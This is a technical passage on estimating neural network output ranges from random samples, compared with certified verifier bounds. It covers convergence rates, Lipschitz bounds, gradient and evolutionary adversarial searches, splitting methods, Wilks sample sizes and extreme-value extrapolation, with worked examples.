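as long as D is no larger than the smallest of the c's. The average shortfall is then about (d! · c₁ · … · c_d / n)^(1/d), times a factor between 0.88 and 1. It shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many samples. This means 4 times as many with two inputs, 32 times with five and 1,024 times with ten.

The shortfall can shrink at this rate even when the extreme is not at a corner. In the two-input network, both extremes are in the middle of an edge, and the shortfall still shrinks like n^(−1/2) because the triangles shrink in both directions as D does. This exponent depends on how many inputs move the output away from its extreme, so an input that has no effect on the output does not change the exponent.

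A sample of 1,000 points can be too small even for a function of four inputs. In *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) tested several search methods on a linear function of four inputs. Each run had up to 1,000 points to get 95% of the way from the function's average to its maximum. Over 100 runs, random search used 985 points on average, so almost every run failed, while a method that starts local searches from random points needed 18. By the corner formula, random search would have needed about 109,000 points on average without the limit.

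Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, used a simulated robot arm to measure how dimension affects sampling error. They sampled starting states, ran the simulation from each, and used the end states to estimate the set of all states the arm could reach. They defined the error as the greatest distance from any point in either set, true or estimated, to the other set. Estimating a reachable set is harder than finding the range of one number, but samples can miss regions in both tasks. The table shows how the error shrank as the number of samples n grew. The last column is calculated from the measured exponent.

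| Links in the arm | State variables | Error shrank like | Samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | n^(−0.28) | 12 times as many |
| 3 | 6 | n^(−0.21) | 27 times as many |
| 4 | 8 | n^(−0.17) | 65 times as many |

These exponents are slightly better than −1/d, which would be −0.25, −0.17 and −0.13. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that uses the end states found so far to choose the next starting states. This improved the exponents to −0.35, −0.27 and −0.22, but they still got worse with each added link. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of independent samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, whatever method turns the samples into an estimate.

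Smooth extremes are somewhat easier to approach. If the output curves like a bowl around a minimum inside the domain, its rise above the minimum grows with the square of the distance from that point. The inputs whose outputs are within D of the minimum then form a region whose radius grows like √D, so p(D) grows like D^(d/2) and the shortfall shrinks like n^(−2/d). *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that the average shortfall shrinks at least this fast. Networks with smooth activation functions can have such bowls, but ReLU networks can't because they are piecewise linear. The better exponent hardly helps when there are many inputs. For 784 inputs and a million samples, n^(−2/d) is still 0.97.

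### A bound from the Lipschitz constant

For most networks p(D) is unknown, but a limit on how fast the output can change gives a lower bound on it. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. Every input within D/L of the worst input then gives an output within D of the extreme. These inputs fill a ball, so p(D) is at least the share of the domain that lies inside the ball.

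To calculate this share, we have to divide by the volume of the domain and leave out any part of the ball that sticks out of it. At a corner of a box, only one part in 2^d of the ball is inside, and no other position is worse. With V_d for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the result is

> P(shortfall > D) ≤ (1 − V_d · (D/2L)^d / volume of the box)^n

This holds as long as D/L is no longer than the shortest side of the box.

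Marzari and colleagues give a version of this bound that omits the division by volume and the correction for the part of the ball outside the domain. These omissions matter in their own two-input example. The network is steepest where y = −27x₁ + 14x₂, so L = √925, or about 30.4. With 10,000 samples, their formula puts the shortfall below 0.30 with 95% confidence. But the shortfall at the minimum averages 0.42 and exceeds 0.30 in about two out of three sets of 10,000 samples. At the same confidence level, the corrected formula gives a bound of 2.4, and the exact p(D) gives 0.82. The paper's main guarantees rely on other results.

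Conversely, leaving out the volume makes the bound far too pessimistic on a box with a volume much smaller than 1, such as a small box around an image.

The part of the ball outside the domain matters more as the number of inputs grows. Noonan and Zhigljavsky calculated how many random points are needed for a 90% chance that at least one lands within a given distance of a random target in a cube with sides of length 1. For 20 inputs and a distance of 1, the usual formula, which counts the whole ball, gives 89 points, but the true number is about 10,800. If the target is a corner of the cube, where a linear function reaches its extremes, only about a millionth of the ball is inside the cube, and about 94 million points are needed.

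Malherbe and Vayatis avoid this problem by using a shrunken copy of the domain instead of a ball. Shrinking a convex domain towards the worst input, until its diameter is D/L, gives a copy that lies entirely inside both the domain and the ball. Its share of the volume is (D / (L · diameter))^d, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two points of the original domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

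> shortfall ≤ L · diameter · (ln(1/δ) / n)^(1/d)

For the minimum of the two-input network, this gives 3.0 with 95% confidence, slightly worse than the 2.4 from the corrected ball.

Both bounds require a value of L that is guaranteed to be large enough. The steepest slope in a sample may be too small, because the sample can miss the steepest part of the network just as it can miss the most extreme output.

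Choosing the points differently cannot improve the exponent −1/d in general. Malherbe and Vayatis show that for any method that only evaluates the function, some function with the given L has an average shortfall of at least a constant times L·n^(−1/d). The functions in their proof, which they consider of little practical interest, are flat except for one narrow spike.

Their method, LIPO, uses L to skip any point that provably cannot beat the best output so far. This helps with few inputs, but Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that LIPO quickly becomes equivalent to random search as the number of inputs grows. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) presents a method that does not require knowing L and whose general guarantee contains the same expression, (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1/d).

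### The sum of many inputs

A sampled range can fall far short of the true range even for a network with a single neuron that adds up d inputs, each between 0 and 1. The true range is [0, d]. IBP finds it exactly because each input appears only once in the sum, so the looseness is 1. The table shows what a million random samples would give on average.

| Inputs | Average shortfall at each end | Sampled width as a share of the true width | Measured ratio |
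|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 94% | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 78% | 1.28 |
| 20 | 4.07 | 59% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 36 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 784 | 353 | 10% | 10 |

For five inputs, the figures follow from the corner formula with every c equal to 1, so p(D) = D^5/120. For 10 and 20 inputs the shortfall is greater than 1, and part of the cut-off piece would lie outside the box. The exact volume subtracts the excess:

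> p(D) = (D^d − d·(D − 1)^d + …) / d!

The correction is negligible for 10 inputs and reduces p(D) by about 8% for 20.

For 100 and 784 inputs, the normal distribution approximates the sum of the inputs accurately enough to estimate the sampled range. The sum of d independent uniform inputs has mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/12), and the largest of a million normal values is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. For 784 inputs, the standard deviation is 8.08, so the sample reaches about 39 above and below the mean of 392. The sampled range is roughly [353, 431], and the true range is [0, 784].

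An image of a handwritten digit in the common 28 × 28 format has 784 pixels. With this many inputs, someone who checked the exact output range against a million random samples would wrongly conclude that it was ten times too wide. Evaluating the network at two inputs, all zeros and all ones, would give the exact range.

More samples barely help: increasing the number from a million to a billion would raise the share of the true range covered from 10% to about 12.5%, and covering half would take more than 10^140 samples. The Lipschitz bound is also of little use here. With L = √784 = 28 and an input domain of diameter 28, it guarantees with 95% confidence that a million samples fall short by at most 771, but the whole range is 784 wide.

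A ReLU network is exactly linear on an input box small enough that no neuron switches between on and off. Linear relaxation then involves no approximation and gives the true output range, but a random sample can still miss most of that range.

The slopes usually have mixed signs, unlike in the plain sum, so the all-lower and all-upper corners may not help. The slopes also differ in size, which makes sampling easier. If c₁, …, c_d are the sizes of the output changes along each side, the samples cover about the same fraction of the true range as they would for a plain sum of (c₁ + … + c_d)² / (c₁² + … + c_d²) inputs, as long as this number is large. If 100 pixels have equal effects and the other 684 have none, this number is 100, and a million samples cover 28% of the true range, compared with 10% if all 784 pixels had equal effects.

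Random sampling gets worse at finding extreme outputs as the input dimension grows, but methods that search for them deliberately do not. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) experimented on images at different resolutions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* and found that small changes that make a classifier fail become easier to construct as the number of pixels grows.

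### What dense sampling can mean

For a sample of n points with d inputs, n^(1/d) is a more useful measure of density than n. It is the number of values each input would have in a grid of n points. For a million points, this is 1,000 values with two inputs, about 16 with five, 4 with ten and 2 with twenty. With more than 20 inputs, the input box has more corners than the sample has points.

A grid with 10 values per input needs 10^d evaluations for d inputs, which is 100,000 for five inputs and 10 billion for ten. At a million evaluations per second, the grid takes just under three hours for ten inputs and 32 years for fifteen. For 784 inputs, it needs 10^784 evaluations.

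Even a grid with ten points along each axis leaves some points in the input space far from any grid point when the network has many inputs. If the grid points are at the centres of equal cells in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the corners of each cell are √d/20 from its centre. This distance is 0.11 for five inputs and 1.4 for 784, which is longer than the side of the cube.

Random points also cover the input space poorly when there are many inputs. Noonan and Zhigljavsky calculated the radius that balls around the sampled points need to cover 90% of a cube with sides of length 1. With ten inputs, the radius falls from 0.81 for 100 points to 0.36 for 100,000. With 50 inputs, it only falls from 2.46 to 1.96. Sobol points, a standard way to spread points more evenly than random sampling, did slightly better with ten inputs and almost the same with more inputs.

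They also found that, with many inputs, balls centred on points drawn from a smaller cube in the middle cover more of the whole cube than balls centred on points drawn from all of it. With 50 inputs and balls of radius 2, 700 points from a cube 0.4 times as wide do as well as 50,000 from the full one. This result could be misleading here because it is about getting close to a typical input. For a linear output, sampling from the smaller cube would also make the sampled range about 0.4 times as wide, because the extremes are at the corners.

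When a Lipschitz constant L is known, a grid can limit the shortfall with certainty, unlike random points. If the box has sides of equal length w, a grid of cell centres keeps the shortfall to at most D when it has at least √d·w·L/(2D) values per input. For D = 1, the two-input network needs 87 values per input, or 7,569 evaluations. For the same D, the sum of d inputs needs d/2 values per input, or about 10 million evaluations for ten inputs and 10^20 for twenty.

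## Worst-case inputs in small regions and how to search for them

The convergence rates in the previous section assume that the output changes steadily around its extreme. A network can also reach an extreme in a tiny region of the input domain, with nothing in the outputs elsewhere to indicate it. Random samples can then miss the extreme even when the network has only one or two input variables.

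### A narrow tent

Three ReLUs are enough to build such a network. For one input x between 0 and 1, let c = 0.5 and h = 5·10⁻⁸, and take

> y = 2·10⁷ · [ReLU(x − c + h) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − h)]

Suppose a network's output is 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 10⁻⁷ around a point c, where it rises linearly to 1 and falls back to 0. The true range is [0, 1]. A million uniform samples all miss the interval with probability (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 0.90, and the sampled range is then [0, 0]. For 95% confidence, it takes 30 million samples to hit the interval and 600 million to get an output within 0.05 of the maximum.

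Suppose a network's output is 0.1·x plus this tent. The true range is [0, 1.05], but most samples of a million points give a range of about [0, 0.1], which looks unremarkable. Even if the verified range exactly matched the true range, the measured ratio of verified width to sampled width would be 10.5.

A network can reach a slope of 20 million with only five layers. If each layer multiplies its input by 30, the slope is 24 million. IBP also performs badly on the tent. It treats the three ReLUs as independent, so it returns a range from minus 20 million to plus 20 million. An exact solver has only four linear pieces to check and finds the exact range, [0, 1], at once.

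### A spike in a trained network

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, report a real case with two inputs. A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. Theirs takes a time t and a position x and returns u, the solution of the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater while the soil holds some of it back:

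> ∂u/∂t = (D/R(u)) · ∂²u/∂x²

Here D is a constant and R(u) expresses how strongly the soil slows the spread. The *residual* is the left side minus the right side, with the network's output in place of u. An exact solution has zero residual everywhere, so a large residual at some point means the network violates the equation there. Because the residual depends on the output's slopes and curvature, it can spike sharply where the output itself looks smooth.

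On 10,000 random points, the largest squared residual was 0.0011. On a million points it was 21.09. (The paper's text calls both numbers residual errors, but its table shows that they are squares. The residuals themselves are about 0.033 and 4.6.)

Eiras and colleagues also computed upper limits that hold on the whole domain. Their method, ∂-CROWN, extends linear relaxation to a network's derivatives. The table compares these certified limits with the sampled maxima for four equations, both given as squared residuals. The last column shows the certified limit divided by the maximum of the larger sample.

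| Equation | Maximum of 10,000 samples | Maximum of a million samples | Certified limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 5.7 |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 7.2 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 1.007 |
| Diffusion-sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 1.012 |

For diffusion-sorption, the limit is at most 1.2% above the true maximum. Someone with only the smaller sample would have calculated a ratio of about 19,000 and probably dismissed the limit as useless.

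Computing the certified limit took 2.4 million seconds, or 28 days, on a laptop because the method had to split the domain about two million times. At each step, it splits the piece whose bound lies furthest outside the sampled range. A poor sample cannot make the result unsound, because the final limits come only from the certified bounds. It can only shift effort between the upper and lower limits, since the method compares every piece with the same two sampled extremes.

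### Why a stable maximum is weak evidence

A common check is to increase the sample size a few times and stop when the maximum settles. This would have worked for the Allen–Cahn network, where the sampled maximum barely changed and the certified limit confirms that it is close to the true maximum. The sampled maximum for the Schrödinger network rose by only 5%, but the certified limit is about seven times as high, and the samples cannot show whether the true maximum is near 0.0008 or near 0.0055.

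The maximum settles early because nearly all the points come from the large, smooth part of the domain. Suppose a spike fills 1/100,000 of the domain. There is an 87% chance that samples of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 points all miss the spike, and their maxima will probably agree closely. Together, the three samples are only as informative as one sample of 14,000 points. A sample of a million points would hit the spike about ten times.

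The sampled maximum can also grow gradually. For the Burgers network, it rose 15-fold between the two sample sizes, and the table gives no evidence that it had stopped rising.

### Random and guided changes with many inputs

With many inputs, random points can miss a region that is neither narrow nor far away. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove this for a classifier whose decision surface, the boundary between two answers, is a flat plane at distance ε from a given input. They draw random points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around this input, where δ is at least ε. With n input variables, the probability that a random point lies across the boundary is

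> P ≤ ½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The same formula applies to an output range. If the output is linear on the ball, the points where it is at least a tenth of the way from its value at the centre to its maximum lie beyond a plane at a tenth of the radius from the centre. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, a random point falls in this region with probability at most 10⁻⁷. The gradient of a linear function, however, points from the centre directly towards the maximum.

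Sutton and colleagues also tested real classifiers. For networks that tell apart pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a gradient-based search found a change that fooled the network on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to five times as long as the one the search found. Only 2.6% of the images had at least one random change that fooled the network. This rose to 41% with changes up to ten times as long.

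That last figure is much higher than the theorem allows. For a flat boundary, 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long should succeed on at most about one image in 5,000. Either the real boundaries curve towards the image, or the gradient search did not find the shortest change. The theorem explains why random changes are inefficient, but it does not reliably predict how often they fail on a trained network.

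Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how guided search depends on the number of inputs. When they raised the image resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the network on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another, so a typical pixel had to change roughly 2.4 to 4.5 times less. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves a similar result for a common type of image network with random weights. A single gradient step is enough to change the answer, and the change needed is on the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of inputs. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers whose widths do not grow too quickly, and it does not cover trained weights.

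*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares random changes with two kinds of guided search. The four networks it tests predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. A method succeeds if altering a few inputs within fixed limits changes the prediction by more than 30%. The gradient-based search took 100 steps from random starting points. The other search, *differential evolution*, uses no gradients. It starts with a population of inputs, creates new ones by adding the difference between two members to the best one so far, and keeps those that improve on their predecessors. The table gives the success rates when each method could alter ten inputs.

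| Network | Random | Gradient | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.6% | 36% | 36% |
| NOMAD | 1.6% | 82% | 66% |
| POD-DeepONet | 8.7% | 6% | 34% |
| S-DeepONet | 8.7% | 44% | 100% |

Gradient search did far better than random changes on three networks and slightly worse on POD-DeepONet, whose output barely depends on most of its inputs. Roy and colleagues attribute gradient search's failure on POD-DeepONet to nearly flat gradients.

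Random search had 50 attempts per case, while differential evolution had a population of 400 and up to 150 generations, for a maximum of about 60,000 runs of the network. Roy and colleagues take the low random success rates as proof that the guided search exploits real structure in the networks, but some of the difference must come from the number of attempts. A fair comparison would give random search the same number of runs.

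### Gradient descent from the best samples

*Projected gradient descent* is the simplest directed search. To find a low output:

1. Take several of the inputs with the lowest outputs from the random sample.
2. At each one, compute the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit change of each input.
3. Move a small step against the gradient, and clip any input that leaves the box back to its limit.
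4. Keep the new point if its output is lower. Otherwise halve the step and try again.
5. Stop when the steps become negligible, and record the point and its output.

For a high output, start from the highest samples and move along the gradient instead (gradient ascent).

The two-input network from the first section is a good test because its minimum of −33 at (2, 1.5) is known. An appendix of *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) gives the weights and the box, which extends 2 in each direction from (0, 1). The descent below starts at the interior point (1, 1), and each step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient. Near this point the output is −27x₁ + 14x₂, so the first step adds 0.27 to x₁ and subtracts 0.14 from x₂.

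| Accepted steps | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | −13 |
| 1 | (1.27, 0.86) | −20.4 |
| 2 | (1.39, 0.92) | −22.2 |
| 7 | (1.99, 1.22) | −31.2 |
| 8 | (2, 1.28) | −31.68 |
| 11 | (2, 1.46) | −32.76 |
| 12 | (2, 1.49) | −32.94 |
| 13 | (2, 1.4975) | −32.985 |

The first step crosses the line where neuron a₂ switches off. The output then becomes −12x₁ − 6x₂, and both inputs rise until x₁ reaches its limit of 2. From there the search moves up the right edge of the box. A twelfth full step would overshoot to x₂ = 1.52, where the output is slightly higher, so the search halves its step.

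This search took 17 runs of the network, including three rejected steps, and a gradient at each accepted point. The remaining shortfall is 0.015, and random sampling would need about 8 million points to get an average shortfall that small.

The advantage can be even greater with many inputs. For the sum of 784 inputs, a million random samples covered only a tenth of the true range. A single gradient shows that the output rises with every input, so running the network twice more, with all inputs at their lower bounds and then all at their upper bounds, gives the exact range.

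### Flat gradients and local optima

Descent from (1, 1) succeeds, but descent from many other starting points fails. When both neurons of the first hidden layer are off, the two-input network's output and gradient are both 0. This happens on a triangle that takes up 5.7% of the box, and a search that starts there cannot move. Other searches enter the triangle later and stop there. The table shows where searches with very small steps end up, depending on where they start.

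| Search | Result | Share of starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | −33, the true minimum | 44% |
| Descent | 0 | 56% |
| Ascent | 18.86, the true maximum | 45% |
| Ascent | 18, at the corner (−2, 3) | 32% |
| Ascent | 0 | 23% |

With ordinary step sizes, a minority of the descents that reach 0 jump past the flat area and continue down to −33.

The corner (−2, 3) is a *local optimum*. Every small move away from it lowers the output, so gradient ascent stops there and misses the higher point elsewhere on the top edge. The search ends the same way whether it has found the highest point or only a local optimum.

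Using several starting points helps, since ten random starts all miss the minimum only about 0.3% of the time. Starting from the samples with the lowest outputs works even better, because a third of the box has negative outputs and every point there leads down to −33. The starting points should be spread out, since ten neighbouring samples usually lead to the same place.

The tent's gradient is zero outside an interval of width 10⁻⁷, so gradient search finds the peak only if a random sample has already landed in that interval. People can also hide a bad input from gradient search on purpose, and a later section uses this to test verifiers.

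A gradient-based search can miss worst-case inputs even when the gradients are not zero. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained in the usual way with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The reinforcement-learning classifiers looked much more robust against a search that used full gradients. When the search used only the sign of each gradient component, the difference never exceeded 4 percentage points. Much of the apparent robustness was therefore probably a failure of the search. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the first search covered a ball of inputs and the second a box.

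Moving every input by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, suits a box and avoids steps that are far too short when the gradient is small. If both versions stall, the results for POD-DeepONet suggest trying a search without gradients next.

### Starting where the verifier's bound is reached

The verifier can also supply starting points for the search. CROWN's linear lower bound has its minimum at a corner of the box, and its linear upper bound has its maximum at a corner. For the two-input network, both are at (2, 3), where the true output is −12. Descent from this corner moves down the right edge and reaches the true minimum, −33, while ascent moves along the top edge and reaches the true maximum, 18.86.

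*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* describes a verifier that uses a similar method. When its relaxed problem yields a counterexample that does not hold for the actual network, the verifier runs gradient descent around that point. According to the paper, this substantially improves its ability to find real counterexamples. But a very loose relaxation can yield a point far from any real extreme.

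When a verifier splits the domain, as ∂-CROWN does, the pieces whose bounds stay high are also natural places to sample. They may contain a spike, or their bounds may be loose.

### Corners and faces

A *face* of the box is the set of points where some inputs are fixed at their limits and the others are free. For two inputs, the faces are the four edges and the four corners. The network's largest and smallest outputs often occur on faces, but uniform samples almost never land on one. Fixing a random selection of inputs at their lower or upper limits and drawing the rest uniformly gives a sample from a face.

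For the two-input network, the average shortfall at the minimum is 1.3 with 1,000 points spread over the whole box, but 0.07 with 250 points on each of the four edges.

With 20 inputs there are about 3.5 billion faces, so a search has to choose among them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does this for images using only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients do not affect it. It starts with every pixel at its upper or lower limit, arranged in random vertical stripes. At each step it picks a random square of pixels, sets each colour in the square to one of its limits, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a wrong answer. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

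Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the limits because successful changes to images usually lie there. In other networks an extreme may lie elsewhere, as both extremes of the two-input network do, and a search of only the corners would miss it. This kind of random search can also get stuck. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove only that a variant of their method, applied to smooth functions, approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the global optimum.

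### Sampling more densely around the current extremes

Another option is to draw a second sample from a small box around the best input found so far, clipped to the input domain. For the two-input network, 10,000 samples have an average shortfall of 0.42 at the minimum. A box with a twentieth of the original width has at most 1/400 of the area, so another 10,000 samples inside it reduce the average shortfall to about 0.02, provided the box contains the true minimum. The search can be repeated with smaller boxes and needs no gradients.

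Sampling again in ever smaller boxes around the best input only refines an extreme that the first sample has already approached. If the first sample missed a higher peak somewhere else, every later sample misses it too. When the network has many inputs, even the best sample may be far from the extreme in most of its coordinates, and a box that shrinks too quickly leaves the extreme outside. Drawing boxes around several of the best inputs and shrinking them slowly reduces both risks but takes more runs.

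### Splitting methods for rare events

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* is a statistical method for estimating the probability of very rare events. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) adapts it to neural networks, mainly to estimate how often random inputs violate a required property. The method also produces inputs that violate it. To search for a low output:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 uniform random points and run the network on them.
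2. Keep the 100 with the lowest outputs, and use the highest of these 100 outputs as the new level.
3. Replace the other 900 points with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy randomly several times, rejecting any move that leaves the domain or raises the output above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs stop falling.

Each round narrows the search to about a tenth of the remaining volume, so eight rounds reach a region that fills one part in 100 million of the domain. For the two-input network, inputs within 0.01 of the minimum fill about 4.5 parts in 100 million. Finding one with 95% confidence takes 66 million runs by plain sampling and would take about 73,000 runs by splitting with ten moves per copy. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round also gives an estimate of the region's volume.

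The method needs outputs that improve gradually on the way to the extreme. Around the tent all outputs are 0, so the method has no basis for choosing survivors. If there are several valleys, the survivors can all end up in one and miss a deeper but narrower one. After a few rounds, many points may also be copies of the same earlier point, and they stay close together if they are moved randomly too few times. Repeating the procedure with new random points is a partial safeguard. If the runs end at different outputs, at least some have missed the extreme.

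### Pooling the results

A sampled range lies inside the true range however its inputs were chosen, so we can pool the results of all these methods, including searches that fail to find a worst-case input.

For the two-input network, outputs at the corners span [−18, 18]. Descent from (1, 1) reaches −32.985, and ascent from (2, 3) reaches 18.86. Together these give a range of [−32.985, 18.86], which is 99.97% as wide as the true range.

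Search programs often work with rescaled inputs, and rounding can push a point slightly outside the box. Before entering the pool, each point therefore needs to be clipped to the original limits and run through the network again at the precision used for the comparison. This ensures that the recorded output comes from an input inside the domain.

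## Statistical guarantees from the sample minimum and maximum

Directed search can widen a sampled range, but it doesn't measure what is still missing. Uniform random samples can bound both the share of the input domain whose outputs fall outside the sampled range and how far outside the worst output lies. A few thousand samples are enough to bound the share without any assumptions about the network, but bounding the distance requires an assumption about the unsampled outputs.

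### The share of inputs outside the range

With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at most a fraction 1 − R of the domain has outputs above the maximum of n random samples. This fails only if every sample misses the fraction 1 − R of the domain with the highest outputs, which has probability Rⁿ. The same guarantee holds for outputs below the sampled minimum, taken alone.

Covering both ends at once takes more samples. Replace each output by its rank, meaning the fraction of the domain with lower outputs. The ranks of n random inputs are n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and they cut that interval into n + 1 gaps. The inputs outside the sampled range fill the first gap and the last one. Any two gaps have the same joint distribution, so the combined length of these two behaves like that of the two topmost gaps. The two topmost gaps are longer than 1 − R together exactly when at most one rank lies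 above R, which has probability Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

> confidence that the sampled range covers at least R = 1 − n·Rⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)·Rⁿ

The statistician Samuel Wilks published sample sizes of this kind in 1941. They hold for any network. If many inputs share the same output, as in the flat part of the two-input network, the coverage is at least as good.

| Share covered | Confidence | Samples for one extreme | Samples for both |
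|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 4,603 | 6,636 |
| 99.9999% | 95% | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |

It is easy to use the wrong column. The R function *WilksFormula*, by Lemaitre and Iooss, provides both versions but defaults to the one for a single extreme. The preprint by Marzari and colleagues applies 1 − Rⁿ to an interval with two sampled ends, and the journal version of December 2025 contains the same mistake. With 4,603 samples, the confidence that the interval covers 99.9% of outputs is 94.4%, not the 99% that this formula gives.

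**The rule of three** is a simpler formula that applies when the interval was fixed before sampling, for example because it is a safety limit. If none of n random inputs gives an output outside the interval, then with 95% confidence at most 3/n of the domain gives outputs outside it. This comes from solving the miss formula in the section on sample size for this share instead of n. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

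The samples define the sampled range, so none of them can fall outside it. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new output falls outside the range of n samples is at most about 4.7/n. The rule of three applies only to a range fixed in advance, so using it on the sampled range requires a second, independent sample with no outputs outside that range. If the two samples are the same size, the chance of this is only about a quarter, however large they are.

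**These guarantees do not depend on the number of input variables.** They limit the fraction of the domain's volume whose outputs fall outside the sampled range, but the extreme outputs can come from a tiny fraction of that volume. For the sum of 784 input variables, a million samples give 95% confidence that this fraction is at most about 5 in a million, yet the sampled range is only a tenth as wide as the true one. For the narrow tent, the region that a million samples usually miss fills one part in 10 million of the domain, so missing it is compatible with the guarantee.

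The share is the rate at which a network's outputs will leave the range if its inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution as the sample. That rate no longer applies if a person or a feedback loop steers the inputs, because rare inputs can then become common. Only the random points count towards n, but adding outputs from other points to the range doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a wider range covers at least as much.

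### Extrapolating past the smallest output

The spacing of the lowest sampled outputs gives some indication of how far the true minimum m lies below them. If the two lowest are far apart, the sample is thin there, and m may be well below both. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, uses this spacing to bound the gap between m and the lowest sample.

It requires only that, close to the minimum m, the fraction of the domain with outputs below y behaves like c(y − m)^a for some constants c and a. This fraction is p(D) from the earlier section on sample size, with D = y − m. The exponent a is 2 for the two-input network, d for a linear function of d inputs with its minimum at a corner, and d/2 for a smooth bowl-shaped function of d inputs.

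Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the smallest and second-smallest outputs, and V₁ and V₂ the fractions of the domain with outputs below them. Once V₂ is known, V₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and V₂, so V₁/V₂ is at most 1 − p with probability 1 − p. Under the assumption, V₁/V₂ equals ((Y₁ − m)/(Y₂ − m))^a. With probability 1 − p, then,

> Y₁ − m ≤ (1 − p)^(1/a) · (Y₂ − m)

Writing Y₂ − m as (Y₁ − m) + (Y₂ − Y₁) and solving for the shortfall gives

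> shortfall = Y₁ − m ≤ (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1)

Laurens de Haan published this approach in 1981. De Carvalho restates the result with the same exponent, −1/a, and sketches the proof in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (2011). De Haan considered uniform sampling and a single minimum point. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* extends the method to other sampling distributions and to functions with several minimum points.

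For the two-input network, the limit holds at the stated confidence, as expected from p(D) = 5D²/11088, which holds exactly up to D = 15, but it is loose. With 10,000 samples, the two lowest outputs are 0.21 apart on average, and for a = 2 and 95% confidence the formula multiplies this gap by 38.5. The resulting limit on the shortfall averages 8.0, while the shortfall averages 0.42. The estimated lower limit on the output is then about −40.6 on average, barely better than the −42 that CROWN guarantees without sampling. At 99% confidence it is about −74, worse than the −56 from IBP.

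The same holds for any a. The average spacing is the average shortfall divided by a, and the multiplier grows almost in proportion to a, so the two effects cancel. The limit averages about 19 times the average shortfall at 95% confidence and about 100 times at 99%. It has to be this wide because the two lowest samples are sometimes close together by chance.

Using more of the low samples helps a great deal. Given the k-th smallest output, the ranks of the k − 1 outputs below it are independent and uniform. The same derivation then gives

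> shortfall ≤ (Yₖ − Y₁) / ((1 − p^(1/(k−1)))^(−1/a) − 1)

For k = 2, this is the formula above. The table compares k = 2 with k = 11 for the minimum of the two-input network, again with 10,000 samples. The last column gives the limit that would follow if both a and c were known.

| Confidence | Average limit, 2 lowest outputs | Average limit, 11 lowest outputs | Limit with c known |
|---|---|---|---|
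| 90% | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 41 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, likewise found that estimates using a growing number of extreme values improve on those using a fixed few, but they require the power law to hold further from the minimum, up to Yₖ instead of Y₂.

### When the extrapolation fails

The exponent a is rarely known. De Carvalho follows de Haan's general recommendation to set it to half the number of inputs, which suits a function shaped like a smooth bowl around its minimum. The two-input network has a = 2, but the recommendation would give 1, so a nominal 95% limit based on the two lowest outputs would hold only 90% of the time. A linear function with its minimum at a corner has the same drop from 95% to 90% for any number of inputs.

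A worse problem arises when the power law holds only in a region the sample never reached. For an output of 0.1·x plus the narrow tent, the two highest of a million outputs are typically about 10⁻⁷ apart and close to 0.1. With a = 1, the 95% limit on the true maximum is about two millionths above the sampled maximum, but the true maximum is 0.95 above it. The outputs follow a power law near the top of the tent, but no sample landed there, and the spacing of outputs elsewhere gives no information about the tent.

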